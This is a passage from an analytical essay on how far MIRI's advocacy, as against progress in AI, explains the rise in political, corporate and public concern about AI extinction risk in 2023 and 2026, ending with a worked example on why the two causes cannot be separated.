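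The term "superintelligence" has had more success in politics. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Four days earlier the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, but China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

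The vocabulary has spread much further than MIRI's conclusion. MIRI uses "superintelligence" for something that governments must prevent, while the accord uses it for something that companies may build if an auditor monitors them. Counting the word's uses would treat both as the same success.

Calls to slow AI development are closer to what MIRI wants, though still well short of a halt. In September 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was open to slowing development, and Amodei called publicly for a slower pace and for independent evaluators. According to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, people who predicted catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, and their fears reached a wide public only after the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents at other companies. Yudkowsky and Soares's bestseller came out during those two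 years, in 2025.

This is some of the best evidence on timing, and it suggests that events persuaded people when a book had not. Geoffrey Hinton's case is consistent with this. Hinton, who had spent his career on neural networks and outside the Institute's circle, said in 2023 that the progress of language models had changed his mind about the danger. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable.

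Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Two others who spoke up that month had ties to the Institute. Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher who was Anthropic's head of alignment, supported Coxon and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who helped assess MIRI's research in 2016, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The incidents gave these men an occasion to speak, but people connected with the Institute had been thinking about the subject for years and already held senior posts.

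The Institute got one term into a textbook before progress in AI could have put it there, and a project that began under the Institute produced the most quoted figure on extinction. Progress in AI explains the shift in researchers' expected dates much better than the Institute's influence does, and it probably explains most of the timing of public alarm in 2023 and 2026.

Dividing the total concern between the Institute and the companies that built the machines is harder, and may be impossible. Suppose that 100,000 people hear a warning and 1% find it credible, which makes 1,000 believers. If ten times as many people heard it, there would be 10,000 believers, and there would also be 10,000 if AI's progress instead raised the share who found it credible to 10%. If both happened, there would be 100,000. Of the 99,000 new believers, the wider audience alone would have produced 9,000 and the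 greater credibility alone another 9,000. The remaining 81,000 needed both, and no survey could divide them between the Institute and the companies.
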